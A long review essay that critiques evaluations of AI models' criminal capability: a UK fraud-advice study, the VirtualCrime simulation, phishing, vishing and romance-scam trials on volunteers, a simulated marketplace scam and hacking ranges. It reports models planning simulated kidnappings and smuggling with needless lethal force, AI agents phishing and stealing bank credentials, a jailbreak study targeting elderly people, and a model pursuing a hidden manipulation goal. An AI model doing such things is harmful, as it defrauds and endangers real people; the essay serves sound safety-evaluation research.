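The omission may have a legal explanation. Mai and colleagues based their risk model on the British offense of fraud by false representation, in the Fraud Act 2006. To commit it, someone must dishonestly make a false representation, knowing that it is or might be untrue or misleading, and intend to make a gain or cause a loss. They don't have to succeed, so an offender whose bank transfer fails has still committed fraud. British law treats handling the proceeds separately, as money laundering. The researchers extended the model backward to include making or possessing materials for a fraud, which are also offenses under the Act, and described the result as covering the full attack cycle. The model covers the offense as the law defines it, but leaves out the later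 steps an offender takes to turn the proceeds into money they can spend.

How much the missing stage matters depends on the type of fraud. In romance scams and CEO fraud, the victim makes the transfer, but the offender still needs an account to receive it. Identity theft can involve opening accounts in other people's names, so it may overlap with that stage. The City of London Police mention reports in which victims believed criminals had used cloned voices to get past telephone banking security checks. If they were right, AI-generated audio, which the study left out, would have helped criminals get access to the money itself.

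### The limits the researchers set out

Mai and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses, the most important being that they did not compare the models with an ordinary web search. Information access is defined by that comparison, but the scores rest on experts' intuition about what is easy to find online. In an earlier version of the abstract, they described measuring the models "relative to a standard web search baseline". In the revised version, they refer more accurately to information typically available on the web, "as assessed by domain experts". The institute still makes the stronger claim in its summary, where it states that most answers created the same level of risk as a basic internet search.

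They also put little effort into drawing out the models' full abilities, and they expect more skilled and persistent users to get more from them. The results therefore probably understate what even the models of 2025 could do.

The third limit is the choice of frauds. The researchers picked scenarios that involve elaborate deception, and point out that results might differ for more common types, such as document forgery, which accounts for 30% of false applications for bank accounts. The study covers romance scams, CEO fraud and identity theft, but not investment fraud, which made up the largest share of the reports of AI-enabled fraud received by the City of London Police. Victims commonly described AI-generated videos of trusted public figures who appeared to endorse an investment, whereas the study tested only text. The police figures may understate the use of text, since a victim is more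 likely to notice a fake video than a well-written message.

### Plans for agents and other media

UK AISI had intended to go further on most of these points. In May 2025, its agenda included plans to compare models with people using internet search, and to test the generation of audio, images and video for purposes such as impersonation. Two months later, it advertised for a research scientist and an engineer to build tests of agents and of other media. It was concerned that agents might sustain large-scale criminal activity without human supervision. The February 2026 study used the long task sequences and expert scoring promised in the agenda, but did not include a human comparison group, other media or agents.

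The institute had by then taken part in one exercise that tested agents on fraud. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, published in July 2025, describes tests by government bodies from several countries and the European Commission. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while the UK led the work on hacking. The fraud and leaks portion had about 1,500 tasks, 1,200 tools for the agents to use and nine languages. Two unnamed models acted as agents, and an agent passed if it behaved safely.

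One model's highest pass rate in any language was about 57% and the other's was about 35%, whereas the best results in an earlier exercise with conversational tasks were around 99%. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The drop suggests that good refusals in conversation may not carry over to agents, which is a reason to be cautious about extending the February 2026 results to them. But failing to behave safely falls well short of completing a fraud, and the published pass rates do not measure how many agents would have obtained any money.

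The exercise also used two language models to judge whether agents had acted safely. One disagreed with human raters in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. For most languages, the models were more lenient than people because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. Judging a long series of actions is probably harder than judging a single written answer, so a model that scores advice well may need checking again before anyone relies on it to score agents.

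The publication list in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* includes no agent-based fraud test after the February 2026 study, at least through October. The institute's later tests of agents on criminal tasks were mostly about hacking. Two other projects are closer to fraud: a partnership with the voice company ElevenLabs on the security of AI voices, also announced in February, and RealityTest, a June benchmark that checks in text and speech whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked.

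## VirtualCrime and whole crimes in a simulated world

The models in the UK institute's fraud study only gave advice. In *VirtualCrime*, a text simulation by Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a model leads a gang through an entire crime while guards, police and bystanders react. The researchers tested eight models on 40 tasks across 11 maps, including a hospital, a prison, a cargo ship and a shopping mall. The tasks range from theft and smuggling to kidnapping and assassination. The researchers first posted the study in January 2026 and last revised it in August. All eight models date from 2025, so the results may understate what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

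### How a turn runs

The simulation has three roles, each played by a language model. The attacker is the model under test. It controls a gang of up to four people and sees only what is visible from their locations. Each turn, it updates its notes and its plan, then declares an action, specifying who does what, to whom, and for how long. A gang member can move at most one location per turn on a map of about 16.

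The judge has access to the whole simulated world. It checks each action on eight points, such as whether the objects exist, whether the person has the necessary skill, and whether the action would set off a security measure. It then lists one to four possible outcomes with a probability for each, and an ordinary program draws one at random. In a published example, a gang tried to move a captured chief executive out of his building. The judge gave a 50% chance of complete success, 30% of success with a complication, 15% of partial success and 5% of failure. The program drew the second outcome, in which the move succeeded but a door frame was scratched.

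The world manager records the direct effects of the gang's actions, may trigger an event such as a power cut, determines how everyone else behaves, and updates what the gang can see. Other people keep to their routines unless something disturbs them, and then they may call the police. The world manager also marks any checkpoint the gang has reached, such as controlling the kidnapping victim, and any critical failure, such as arrest or death.

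The gang wins when it has met every required checkpoint and loses when it suffers a critical failure. To save computing costs, the program also stops a run after 60 turns, or after 30 turns in a row without a new checkpoint. Each model ran every task three times, for 120 runs in total. Unlike AgentHarm's score, the success rate gives no partial credit. A win is an end-to-end completion, but only in a simulated world and only up to the last checkpoint.

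### Good turns and lost runs

Tang and colleagues measure how often a turn avoids failure and how often a run ends in a win. The two rates can differ widely, as they do for three of the models.

| Model | Turns without failure | Runs won |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2% | 14.2% |
| Doubao 1.6 | 79.9% | 70.8% |

Doubao 1.6, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, failed on a fifth of its turns but won more than twice as many runs as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which failed on about an eighth. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between the share of failed turns and runs won is zero. Eight models are too few to show that the two are unrelated (the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.7), but the share of failed turns is clearly not a substitute for measuring runs won.

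Among the other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 won 61.7% of its runs and the chat version of GPT-5 won 16.7%. Doubao 1.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each won 95% of the tasks at least once in three tries. By the same measure, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-Max each won about 90%, GPT-4.1 won 60%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 32.5%.

Part of the explanation is that a failed turn is often harmless. One published win took 34 turns. If each turn had an independent 79.9% chance of avoiding failure, the chance of completing 34 turns without one would be about one in 2,000. Nearly all of Doubao's long wins must therefore have included failures that it recovered from. Qwen3-Max recovered from one in a smuggling task, finding another way to collect the cargo after guards drove off its speedboat. An arrest ends the run at once, but the per-turn measure counts it the same as a minor setback.

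It also rewards turns that achieve little. Actions that the judge classes as not risky, such as watching a building or walking down a corridor, cannot fail under the rules, though the judge can still rule them impossible. A gang that keeps watching a restaurant therefore improves its average without getting any closer to the crime.

This may be what happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an earlier version of the paper, only three of the model's 120 runs involved an injury or death, and the researchers attribute its low success to safety training. They may be right, but a model that was simply bad at committing crimes would also lose. Caution is a poor explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro's losses. Somebody was hurt or killed in 24 of its runs, and it won only a third of those. But these violent losses account for only about 16 of the 84 runs it failed to win, so most of its failures remain unexplained.

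The turn limits could explain some of the rest. In the 34-turn win, a kidnapping led by Claude Haiku 4.5, the gang spent 20 turns watching the victim and preparing a fake taxi, and she got into it sometime between turns 21 and 26. If having her under control was the first checkpoint, the gang reached it only four to nine turns before the program would have stopped the run, and a slower attacker with an equally good plan would have scored zero.

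Tang and colleagues do not break down how the unsuccessful runs ended. A breakdown would separate the explanations fairly well, because a reckless gang gets arrested and a cautious one runs out of turns. Without it, a 30% success rate could describe a model that the police usually catch or one that usually takes too long, and the two would pose different risks outside the simulation.

### One model as attacker, judge and world manager

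Doubao 1.6 was the judge and the world manager in all 960 main runs. It was also the attacker that won most often, so the results may be biased in its favor.

Studies disagree on whether language models prefer their own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every model tested as a judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even with the names hidden. But in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues had models judge sets of story constraints, which carry no writing style, and found that the preference disappeared when authorship was hidden. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured preference to judges' uncertainty about the right answer. VirtualCrime's judge receives the rules, the world and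 the action without the attacker's name, which should reduce any self-preference but may not eliminate it.

The researchers tested for favoritism by having four judge models score the same 374 turns. Doubao 1.6 rated its own turns as the attacker 3.3 percentage points above its average for all attackers. The other three judges rated those turns 4.1 points above their averages, so Doubao scored itself slightly lower, relative to its average, than the others did. Scores were also within the normal range in the four cases where a judge scored another model from its own company.

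That is good evidence about the per-turn measure, but that measure does not predict wins. A win depends on the world manager marking the checkpoints, which the check did not cover. For instance, Doubao as world manager might be more likely to accept that a victim is "under control" when the description matches how it would phrase it. There is no direct evidence that this happened.

Runs with a different referee would be a better test, and some exist. Gemini 3 Flash served as judge and world manager for 140 runs and GPT-5.4 for 63, with seven of the eight attackers. However, Tang and colleagues do not report how many of these runs each attacker won. The win rates would be rough, since 20 runs per attacker leave a margin of error of around 22 points either way, but they could show whether Doubao's lead of more than 50 points over Claude Sonnet 4.5 holds with a different referee.

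Self-preference could not explain the whole pattern, because Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-Max come from other companies and also did well with Doubao as referee. The more serious uncertainty is how strict the referee was overall. On the same turns, the average estimated chance of avoiding failure was 71.4% with GPT-5.4 as referee, 81.8% with Doubao 1.6 and 87.0% with a newer Doubao model. GPT-5.4's estimates therefore imply more than twice as many failures as the newer Doubao model's. Changing the referee might not alter the ranking of attackers, but it would probably alter a figure like 70.8%.

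### Plausible stories

Two language models, Doubao 1.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also rated how sophisticated each run was, on a five-point scale for each of four skills. The attackers were most sophisticated at deception and coordination. In the earlier version of the paper, Qwen3-Max got the top score for deception in 25.2% of its runs, whereas no model got the top score for technical skill in more than 3.5% of its runs. Doubao 1.6 seldom got the top score for any skill, so winning did not require much sophistication.

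These results reflect a world made of text, where deceiving a guard means writing a story that another language model accepts as plausible. In the smuggling scenario that Qwen3-Max won, customs officers release the containers after receiving a forged email from headquarters. An accomplice later stages a fall that knocks the contraband into the sea, where a fake fishing boat picks it up. The judge is instructed to avoid the logic of films and video games, but it isn't clear that it did so here.

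Other studies suggest that simulated people are too easy to deal with. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play the same customers in a standard test of customer service agents. The simulated customers were "excessively cooperative", and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. However, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated customers made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too weak on the hardest ones. Neither result transfers directly to simulated guards, because a guard, unlike a customer, does not want the agent to succeed. But if simulated customers seldom push back, simulated guards may well be too trusting.

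Keeping track of an action's consequences is also difficult. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict the result of the next action from a history of events in a software environment. The best of 20 models, GPT-6 Astra, was right 49.57% of the time. When the action also changed things it did not name, average accuracy across models was 5.1%. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that accuracy falls sharply when an action changes the state of the world, and warns of "silent state drift", in which the simulator's record becomes wrong without any visible error.

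Crimes often fail because of effects of this kind. Someone who breaks a lock also changes what the guard will notice on the next round, and a world manager that overlooks this makes the crime too easy. It could also make the crime too hard by forgetting a bribe the gang has paid. Still, VirtualCrime needs only a reasonable answer, not the exact one GlobeBench requires, since a real guard might do any of several things. VirtualCrime also gives the world manager a written record of the world at each step, so it does not have to remember everything. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that language models trained for the purpose can keep a text world coherent over long stretches, but in VirtualCrime, Doubao worked from prompts alone.

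Tang and colleagues answer the objection with human ratings. Two annotators with graduate-level education read about 200 critical turns from 25 runs and rated them on a scale from one to five. The average rating was 4.30 for the judge's probabilities and 4.57 for the world manager's updates. In more than 90% of cases, neither annotator gave a negative rating.

This shows that the simulation usually makes sense from one turn to the next, but it is weaker evidence that the outcome of a whole run is reliable. If as many as one turn in ten contained something an annotator would reject, a 34-turn run would contain about three such turns, and one wrongly marked checkpoint can decide the result. The annotators also had no real crime to compare the turns with, so they too were judging whether a story was plausible.

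The human players' results also indicate how forgiving the simulated world is. For the earlier version, three AI researchers each tried 19 of the tasks, and at least one of them succeeded on five (26.3%). In the revised study, at least one of up to three players succeeded on 19 of the 40 tasks. These players used a web page that drew the map and showed what their gang could see, so they didn't have to read raw logs, which may partly explain the better result. If they had as little criminal experience as the AI researchers, their success on nearly half of a list that includes hijackings and prison breaks suggests that the simulated crimes are easier than real ones. Comparing the players with the models is more informative, because everyone faced the same simplified world. Doubao 1.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved about twice as many tasks as the people did, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved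 fewer than the people.

### More harm than the task required

The revised study counts only harm beyond what the task needs, because some tasks are violent by definition and counting every injury would mostly measure which tasks a model attempted in earnest. For each type of crime, the researchers set a maximum level of force against people and a maximum level of damage to property. A theft requires neither, a robbery requires some force, and only an assassination requires killing. A run counts as over-harm if the attacker exceeds either maximum.

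A keyword-based program classifies the attacker's own description of each action and ignores the decisions of the judge and the world manager. An attempted killing therefore counts even if it fails, and most of the doubts about Doubao as referee don't apply to this measure. The researchers checked the program on 1,198 turns, using labels from another language model and their own reading of every turn it had flagged. Correcting the mistakes they found changed each attacker's over-harm rate by at most 2.5 percentage points.

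The eight attackers and 40 tasks make 320 pairs, with three runs each. There was no over-harm in 230 pairs. Over-harm occurred in one run for 53 pairs, in two for 31 and in all three for six, for a total of 133 of the 960 runs, or about 14%. Destroyed property was the most common excess, but in 19 pairs the attacker used lethal force on a task that did not call for it. A count of wins would not reflect over-harm, since a theft in which the gang kills a guard is scored the same as one that nobody notices.

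Judging by the earlier figures, violence seems to have helped some attackers and hindered others. Doubao 1.6 won 20 of its 26 runs in which somebody was injured or killed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro won about a third of its own such runs. Those counts include violence that the task required, so they do not show whether violence beyond that was useful.

### Where a run ends

VirtualCrime includes some of the exit. The gang can lose by being arrested on the way out, and the goal of a prison break is to escape. In the kidnapping led by Claude Haiku 4.5, the gang reached monetization, negotiating a ransom and accepting a smaller sum in exchange for a transfer within hours. None of the models in the UK institute's fraud study had to reach that stage.

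A VirtualCrime run stops once the gang has met its checkpoints, so it leaves out any later investigation, such as a detective reviewing the camera footage or a bank tracing the ransom. In the smuggling scenario, the run ends when the gang recovers the contraband, before anyone has to sell it.

Two language models rated each gang on four skills, one of which was covering its tracks. This score is separate from whether the gang wins the run, so a gang can win after leaving evidence everywhere. The models rated only what the gang tried to do, so planting false clues earned the top mark even if the clues would have misled no one or the gang lost. The two models agreed less on this skill than on the other three.

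## Scams and phishing tested on volunteers

In VirtualCrime, a language model decided whether a guard believed the gang's story. Other researchers have had AI systems email, message or telephone human volunteers. A person is a better stand-in for a victim than a language model is, but volunteers have to consent, learn the truth afterward and come to no harm. Most of these experiments therefore end with a harmless step, such as clicking a link or installing an app, instead of a payment. They reveal less about a whole scheme when an offender would still have much to do after that point.

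### Clicks on phishing emails

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors each message to its recipient. Their tool worked without human help, using a GPT-4o agent to search the web for information about each target and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write an email based on the resulting profile. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. Each email cost about four cents to produce, and a person needed about 34 minutes to do the same work.

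The researchers recruited the 101 volunteers mainly through universities. The volunteers expected targeted marketing emails and had not been told about phishing. About 25 people received each kind of email. The click rate was 12% for an adapted spam message, 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for the fully automated emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct.

The AI matched the experts, but the groups were so small that each figure has a margin of error of up to 20 points. The comparison also favored the AI, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the AI wrote a different one for each person. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, let human writers tailor their emails too. They ran the experiment as part of a university's phishing awareness training, with about 7,700 recipients.

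| Type of email | Clicks, 101 volunteers (2024) | Clicks, 7,700 recipients (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 3.9% |
| Tailored by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| One expert email for the whole group | 54% | not tested |
| Tailored by people | not tested | 24.2% |

In the larger study, people's tailored emails did more than twice as well as the AI's. The choice of models may explain part of the gap, since Czybik and colleagues used only open models on local hardware and regard their result as a lower bound. Clicks were much rarer overall, perhaps because most of these recipients had not recently signed up to receive emails from researchers.

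Both studies ended when the volunteer clicked the link. A real phisher would then need the victim to enter a password and get past any further security check, and would have to get the money out. Many people who click go no further, like most visitors to the Storm botnet's pharmacy. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, the journal version of the 2024 study, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) nevertheless describe these as end-to-end campaigns and estimate that automation makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable. That estimate depends on how much money a click brings in, which the experiment could not measure.

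In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) also use "end-to-end" for a process that ends with a click. They recruited 108 older people through two seniors' organizations in California. The volunteers understood the study to be about behavior and email. Each person received one to three AI-written messages, 268 in all. Twelve people (11%) clicked on a link, which took them straight to a page about the study. Given the sample size, the true rate could be from about 6% to 18%.

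Heiding and Lermen call these 12 people "compromised", but clicking did not cost them any money or reveal a password. The trial had no emails written by people for comparison, so it cannot show whether AI made the deception more effective. One of the 12, a retired physician aged 85, told the researchers about a recent real scam that got much further and failed because the bank declined the transaction.

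Some studies can't measure actual clicks. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether phishing works better when it mentions the target's coworkers and projects. Testing this in real inboxes would have meant sending people highly personal deceptive emails at work. Instead, 180 working adults supplied details about their own jobs and rated the emails that GPT-4o wrote from them. The emails had four levels of detail, and each extra level raised by 28% the odds that someone would say they'd open the link, which roughly doubles the odds from the lowest level to the highest. But participants only said what they would do, and they knew every email was fake.

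### A week of conversation and an app

Romance-baiting scams take weeks or months. A scammer befriends or courts someone online, steers them to a fake cryptocurrency investment platform that shows invented profits, and keeps asking for more money until the victim runs out or gives up. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from these operations in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

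In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% worked on finding victims and winning their trust. The other 13% handled management, technology, money laundering and the stage in which victims pay. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward said that their operations used AI every day, routinely to translate and polish messages and draft replies. None reported a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than AI models. They also said that senior specialists take over to extract the money, because a mistake at that stage can waste weeks of preparation.

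AI might therefore replace most of a scam compound's workforce without taking over the stage that brings in the money. The gang's costs would fall if AI became cheaper than its workers. Its income would rise only if the senior specialists could handle more victims, or if the victims who reached them were more trusting.

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI agent wins more trust than a person does. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an AI agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the conversation. Both partners followed agendas based on real scammers' playbooks, though the researchers kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

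The volunteers trusted the AI more than the human partner (p = 0.007 for the overall score), and 46% installed the AI's app, compared with 18% for the human's. The trust result is reasonably strong for such a small study because every volunteer rated both partners. The AI scored clearly higher on emotional trust and connection, but its lead on reliability was not statistically significant.

The compliance result is less certain, because the percentages correspond to ten people and four. An exact test for paired data gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.18, depending on how many volunteers installed both apps. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human partners recommended a puzzle app, and they used different pretexts, so some volunteers may have preferred one app to the other. The human partners came from a university, had six hours of training, and did this as part of their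 regular jobs. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers, with months of practice, would probably do better.

The app stood in for the fake investment platform. A real victim who installed such an app would still have to deposit money, usually several times, and the gang would have to launder it. The researchers therefore warn against treating 46% as a prediction of financial loss. The volunteers had instructions to keep talking, so the experiment also left out the beginning of the scam, when many targets stop replying.

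When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since nearly everyone who had voiced doubts during the week had ended up believing that the partner was human. But people can easily dismiss a doubt when they are asked to try a free app, and they might take it more seriously if they were about to invest their savings.

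### Phone calls and bank transfers

Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, came much closer to testing an actual theft by leaving out persuasion. A voice agent running on GPT-4o operated a web browser while talking to a researcher who played a credulous victim. In the bank scam, it had to obtain the victim's username, password and security code, log in to the bank's real website and send a transfer. The researchers tried each of five scams five times and checked whether the agent had reached the intended end state.

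| Scam | Success rate | Actions per success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a Gmail login | 60% | 5 | $0.28 |
| Stealing an Instagram login | 40% | 4 | $0.19 |
| Cryptocurrency transfer | 40% | 16 | $0.12 |
| Gift card theft, posing as the tax agency | 20% | 13 | $0.17 |
| Bank transfer | 20% | 26 | $2.51 |

Nine of the 25 attempts succeeded (36%). Each scam was attempted only five times, so the rates for individual scams are very rough. One success in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 72%. For many of the scams, most failures happened because the agent misheard what the victim said, such as a password. The bank transfer also ran into errors on the bank's complicated website. In the transfer described in detail, actions failed five times and the agent recovered by trying again.

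The costs cover only the successful calls. If failed calls cost about the same, each successful bank transfer would cost around $12.50 in model fees, which is still small compared with what a thief could steal.

The five end points differ greatly in how close they bring a thief to having usable money. A stolen Gmail or Instagram login only gives access to an account. The bank transfer moved money, but the supposed victim was part of the research team and had no reason to ask for a refund. A thief would probably still need a money mule. The cryptocurrency transfer came closest because no bank could undo it, although a thief would still have to convert the coins to cash.

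Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, studied the persuasion that Fang and colleagues left out, in this case phishing by phone ("vishing"). They recruited 240 people online to play a secretary at a fictitious company and gave them a file of invented facts about it. Each volunteer took three calls from an AI system. In one of the calls, the AI tried to get a manager's phone number, the secretary's login or the secretary's social security number. The volunteers did not know that the callers were AI or that any of them had bad intentions.

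Overall, 52% of the volunteers gave away the information. The rate was 77% among those the researchers had told only to be professional, and 33% among those who had heard that such calls had already targeted the company. Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16. The test ended when a volunteer disclosed an invented secret, but a real attacker would still have to use the information. Volunteers may also guard a made-up password less carefully than their own, or more carefully if they think protecting it is the point of the exercise.

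Multiplying the two studies' results suggests that roughly one call in ten would end in a bank transfer (52% of 20%), but only if people who need persuading are otherwise as easy to deal with as a researcher who cooperates from the start. Figueiredo and colleagues found that longer calls succeeded less often, and that their system often interrupted people who were spelling out a password or number. A wary victim who spells slowly would make both problems worse. Speech recognition has probably improved since 2024, so these failures may now be less common.

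### A simulated buyer who pays

A test can easily include the payment when no real person is involved. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, tested ten current models on a common marketplace scam in which the seller offers a free item, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. The same model played both seller and buyer in each of 1,200 conversations. Squire scored each conversation by what happened to the buyer's money, whereas the UK institute scored advice. The buyer paid in advance in 737 conversations (61%). Running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment.

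This scoring method captures outcomes that a count of refusals would miss. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol Pro seldom refused to play the seller. But with the most careful buyer, each model agreed to payment on delivery in 26 to 30 of its 30 conversations, which kept the buyer safe.

The 61% figure has little meaning outside the simulation, because it depends on the mix of buyers. Squire wrote four buyer characters, who all wanted the furniture, were willing to pay for delivery, and had instructions about what would convince them. Three paid in 76% of their conversations. The fourth, who wanted evidence that the seller was a traceable person, paid in 17%.

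Some models got past this fourth buyer by inventing a name and phone number. Kimi K3 gave a number in 16 of these conversations and received a payment every time. But the simulation didn't allow phone calls, so the buyer couldn't check the number. A real buyer could have called it before paying, though many people wouldn't bother for a fee of $35 or $70.

Squire says a working scam would also need a real listing, an account the marketplace doesn't delete, and a way to move the money. Holding the conversation for a cent or two doesn't lower the cost of any of these.

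### Why the payment is so hard to test

Ethics boards allow researchers to deceive volunteers under certain conditions. Gressel and colleagues had to show that the risks were no greater than those of everyday online messaging, that telling people in advance would ruin the experiment, and that no honest design would work. They screened volunteers for distress, checked the chats twice a day, and explained everything to the volunteers immediately afterward, letting them delete their data if they wished. They kept the study to seven days to limit emotional attachment, although real romance scams can last for months.

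Other researchers avoid deception altogether and stop even earlier. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), volunteers knew that they would hear both human and synthetic voices in recordings of phone scams. The clips contained only the opening of each call, before the caller asked for anything.

Explaining the test afterward can largely undo the effects of clicking a link or installing a harmless app. It does less to undo the experience of losing savings to a trusted friend, even if the researchers return all the money. Telling volunteers in advance that they will be repaid would protect them, but it would also remove most of their reason to hesitate, which the experiment needs to measure.

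*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) partly got around this by using very small sums. Its nine experiments, run at Google DeepMind, had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. In the finance experiments, people thought they were testing an investment platform. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them toward one of two invented funds, while others read information cards that favored one fund. Everyone then received a bonus, $1 in the American version, which they could keep or invest in the strategy they had chosen.

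People who had talked to the AI were more likely to stake some of the bonus than those who had read the cards. Instructing the AI to use manipulative tactics did not significantly change how likely they were to do so. In the experiments on public policy, where the researchers counted such tactics, they appeared in 30.3% of the AI's responses with that instruction and 8.8% without it. A test that scored only the AI's messages would therefore have rated the two versions very differently, although they were about equally persuasive.

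Participants decided whether to stake a one-dollar bonus, but no investment took place. They believed that the money was at risk, which makes this a better measure of financial behavior than an app or a click. But the researchers had just given them the dollar, and the platform looked like part of the study. Akbulut and colleagues write that causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible, so they looked for small effects that might indicate larger ones. Nobody knows how well a result for one dollar predicts what people would do with their savings.

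Using volunteers does not help test the stages of a scam that follow the payment. A realistic test of those stages would have to deceive a bank that had not agreed to take part, or recruit someone to act as a money mule.

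## Simulated company networks from The Last Ones to Zero Energy

A company's computer network is much easier to imitate than a bank or a victim. Testers can build one from ordinary software, let an agent attack it as often as they like, and then check what the agent controls. Whether an action works depends on the simulated machines, whereas VirtualCrime uses a language model to judge whether an outcome is plausible. But these tests stop well before an offender would make money.

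### From puzzles to networks

The UK institute has tested models' hacking ability since 2023, first with questions in chat, then with capture-the-flag puzzles, and later with cyber ranges. The puzzles have four levels of difficulty, and the hardest is meant for people with at least ten years' experience in security. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete a puzzle at that level before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced a year later, succeeded 73% of the time.

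The institute built ranges because even expert puzzles test one skill at a time, with the agent already placed in front of a weakness. A real intruder has to work out how to get from one machine to the next.

The Last Ones is a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four connected parts. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Across all ten, it completed an average of 22 steps, or 69%, which is close to its puzzle score but well above its 30% rate of finishing the whole attack.

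The average also hides how uneven Mythos Preview's runs were. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never completed a run. When Mythos Preview failed, it typically got only slightly further than Opus 4.6. Most of its six-step lead came from the three runs it completed.

### Five ways to describe the same model

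| Measure | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert puzzles solved | 73% | Whether it can link skills together |
| Average steps on The Last Ones | 22 of 32 | Whether any run finished |
| Best run | 32 of 32 | How often that happens |
| Complete runs | 3 of 10 | How far the failed runs got |
| Human time for a complete run | About 20 hours | What the model's own run cost |

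The average number of steps completed was most useful while no model could finish, because it distinguished between models that all had a completion rate of zero. The share of complete runs matters more for an attacker who needs to compromise the whole network. The best run shows that an attack is possible, which may be enough for someone who can keep trying. If three in ten attempts succeed, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success.

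The 20 hours are an estimate for the whole range, and some steps take longer than others, so we can't credit a model with 14 hours of expert work for completing 22 steps. The steps probably also differ in difficulty. If they were equally hard and each run ended at the first failure, a model that averaged 22 steps would finish about 46% of runs. With only ten runs, the gap between that and the observed 30% could easily be chance, but other models have clearly got stuck at particular points. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

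Ten runs are also too few for fine comparisons between models. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. According to gentic.news, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to finish The Last Ones, did so in 2 of 10 attempts but scored 71.4% on expert puzzles, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. By those figures, GPT-5.5 was better at puzzles and worse on the range. But the institute's earlier figure of 73% for Mythos Preview would put that model ahead on puzzles. And Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, from May, gives GPT-5.5 three successes in ten on the range, which would tie the two models there.

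The open-weight models are a better example of the two kinds of score differing, because both models did worse on the ranges than their puzzle scores would suggest. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the puzzles but only the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the puzzles, but on The Last Ones it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the strongest models even when it came out. UK AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has many puzzles and few ranges. It also points out that when a run stalls, it is unclear whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task.

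The models rank differently again on cost. A run of the maximum permitted length on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one Opus run, but the extra attempts would only help if its failures were due to chance rather than the same obstacle every time. Cost per complete run would be a more useful measure, but it can't be calculated for a model that has never completed one.

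In May, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the institute as saying that the model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and no model had finished it before. The increase from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but finishing Cooling Tower as well makes a real improvement more likely.

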